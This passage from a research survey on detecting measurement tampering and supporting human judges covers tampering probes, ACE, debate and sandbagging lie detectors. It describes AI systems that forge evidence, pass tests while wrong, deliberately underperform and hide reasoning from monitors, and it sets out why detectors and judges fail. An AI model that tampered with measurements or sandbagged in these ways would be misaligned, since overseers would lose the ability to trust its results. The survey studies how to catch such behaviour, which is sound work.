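| Stories about an AI with a profit target | the AI plans to forge the bank's website | the tampering probe did best but was far from perfect |
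| Properties of a text | unrelated edits add the features that the checks look for | the tampering probe beat the simple methods but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Correctness of a program | a wrong program passes the listed tests | the simple methods beat the tampering probe |

On the stories, probes trained on trusted cases had an AUROC significantly below 0.5, so they ranked fake successes above real ones more often than not. The trusted stories were deliberately simple. In the untrusted ones, the AI often made real profits by means that sounded like tampering, such as hacking or forgery. A rule that was right on every trusted story could therefore do worse than guessing on the untrusted ones. Roger and colleagues found that a probe trained with the withheld answers was almost perfect on this dataset, so the model did represent the difference between real and fake successes.

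The tampering probe depends on some attempts failing visibly. The text and program datasets contain no strong evidence of failed tampering, and a system that tampers only when it predicts full success would leave none either.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong et al., 2025) instead tests diverse heads on the diamond and story datasets. Its method, ACE, trains two heads to fit the trusted labels, finds the unlabelled inputs on which the heads already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those inputs. Earlier work had applied ACE to the coin game, and this paper publishes ACE's loss function.

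The selection step needed no labels. In these datasets, tampering occurs only when the real outcome is bad, so whenever the heads disagree, the truthful head should answer "no". Daniels and colleagues allowed only this kind of disagreement during training. If training succeeds, the truthful head answers "yes" only when both heads do, so choosing it is equivalent to accepting a plan only when all the candidates agree that it is safe.

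The tampering probe had the highest AUROC on both datasets, with 0.985 on the diamond data and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within one percentage point of it on the diamond data and clearly beat the simple methods on the stories. DivDis also beat the simple methods but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories. Roger and colleagues had reported 0.95 and 0.86 for the tampering probe. Daniels and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from random starting values and the order of the data. If so, a single set of runs is weak evidence of how the probe ranks, since its score on the stories can differ by 10 points without any change to the method.

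ACE also benefited from a good assumption about how common tampering was. Daniels and colleagues configured it for disagreement on at least 10% of the untrusted inputs, and about 10% were in fact fake successes. In their tests on images and text, ACE did poorly when the intended and misleading rules disagreed less often than the assumed minimum. A designer who cannot recognise tampering would need another way to estimate how common it is.

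The rule for picking the head would fail if someone tampered with the evidence to make a success look like a failure. Some of the stories contain such attempts, but the score excludes cases with negative measurements, so it does not penalise a method for being too pessimistic about those cases.

### Helping the judge

A designer can help people answer hard questions instead of avoiding those questions. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges which is right. This is the selection problem on a single input, where each answer belongs to a candidate head and the judge's verdict is a label. To choose a head that will answer many questions, the designer would hold debates on several inputs where the heads disagree and keep the head whose answers win more often.

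In the earlier example, where the better head is right on 80% of disagreement inputs, lowering a judge's random error rate from 40% to 10% cuts the verdicts needed from about 185 to 11. Helping the judge matters most when it brings the error rate below 50%, because above 50%, more verdicts make choosing the wrong head more likely.

Mallen and colleagues describe the first results on judging with AI assistants as promising. These results come from Bowman and colleagues, and from Saunders and colleagues in *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022). Two papers on debate state positive findings in their titles: *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and *Debating With More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024).

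A judge's average accuracy is not enough to predict whether selection will succeed. Suppose a judge with help is right on 80% of 1,000 test questions, and two heads disagree on 100 of them. The judge could be right on 84% of the other 900 and on only 45% of those 100. If the truthful head is right on all 100, it would match 45 of the judge's verdicts and its rival would match 55. An experiment on selection therefore has to report the judge's accuracy on the questions where the heads disagree.

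The comparison should also include the assistant's accuracy without the judge. If people are right 60% of the time on their own and 80% of the time with an assistant that is also right 80% of the time, they may just be accepting its answers. Using their verdicts to choose the hypothesis would then be no better than letting the assistant choose, and would repeat its systematic mistakes.

Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than people or the model's own output, as long as it errs on different questions. If a judge and a probe are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, they agree on 68% of the questions and are right on 94% of those. If they make the same mistakes, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time.

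In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that existing forms of debate may not be enough for the questions that matter most in AI safety research. The paper reports no experiments of its own. Debate is meant to reduce a hard question to smaller ones that a judge can answer, but some of the smaller questions may still require difficult judgements. For instance, to decide whether an AI system is secretly pursuing its own aims, the judge may have to assess the relevance of an experiment on a different model. Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking up the question helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true.

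Their other objection is that the parts may not be independent. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. If the papers were independent and each doubled the odds that the system was safe, together they would multiply the odds by 1,024. If the other nine repeated the first paper's evidence, the odds would only double. A judge could assess every paper correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods do not deal with this satisfactorily.

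### Stand-ins for questions that nobody can check

All these experiments substitute answers that researchers know for answers that nobody can check, and the two may differ in kind. Anyone with a calculator can check the hardest sums in the quirky-model experiments, and people supplied the withheld labels on the political claims. Such tests show whether a method works when its user lacks an answer that someone else has, but not whether a model represents undiscovered answers in a form that a probe could read or a judge could understand.

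The mistakes in these experiments may also differ from those that models make in practice. Mallen and colleagues chose Bob's mistakes in advance, and Roger and colleagues wrote the templates for tampering with the diamond by hand. Training a model to win people's approval would tend to remove the mistakes people notice and leave the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some unfamiliar mistakes as well. For example, a research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A method that does well on the mistakes researchers thought of could still miss both of these kinds.

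It can also be unclear what a stand-in tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that researchers often cannot verify that models trained to lie believe the opposite of what they say, which makes both successes and failures at detecting their lies hard to interpret. If a model trained to give a wrong answer has come to represent that answer as true, a probe that outputs it has read the model's belief correctly. The quirky models partly avoid this problem, because a probe trained with correct labels could read the right answer from the final layer almost as well in Bob's contexts as in Alice's, with AUROCs of 0.862 and 0.867. The model therefore still encoded the right answer in Bob's contexts, although this does not show that it believed that answer.

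Labelled cases can contain an accidental cue. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. The detectors caught 89% of deceptive texts when the texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. They had learned to recognize which model wrote a text. Labels from the mixture could not have revealed this, just as labelled photos of cows in pastures cannot reveal that a classifier is detecting grass.

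Success with one kind of lie is also weak evidence of success with others. Anthropic cites Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark on which lie detectors did not carry over from one kind of lie to another. Questions that nobody can check may involve yet another kind, and researchers would have no labels to show them that a detector had failed.

Bowkis and colleagues recommend that future experiments use two kinds of stand-in for questions that people cannot judge. The first is questions that experts can answer but non-experts cannot, as in sandwiching. The second is research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended, so that the model must judge them without having seen the result. The research problems are closer to questions that nobody can check, because at one time nobody could check them. But people eventually solved them, and the questions that remain open may be harder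 to judge for the same reasons that they are still open.
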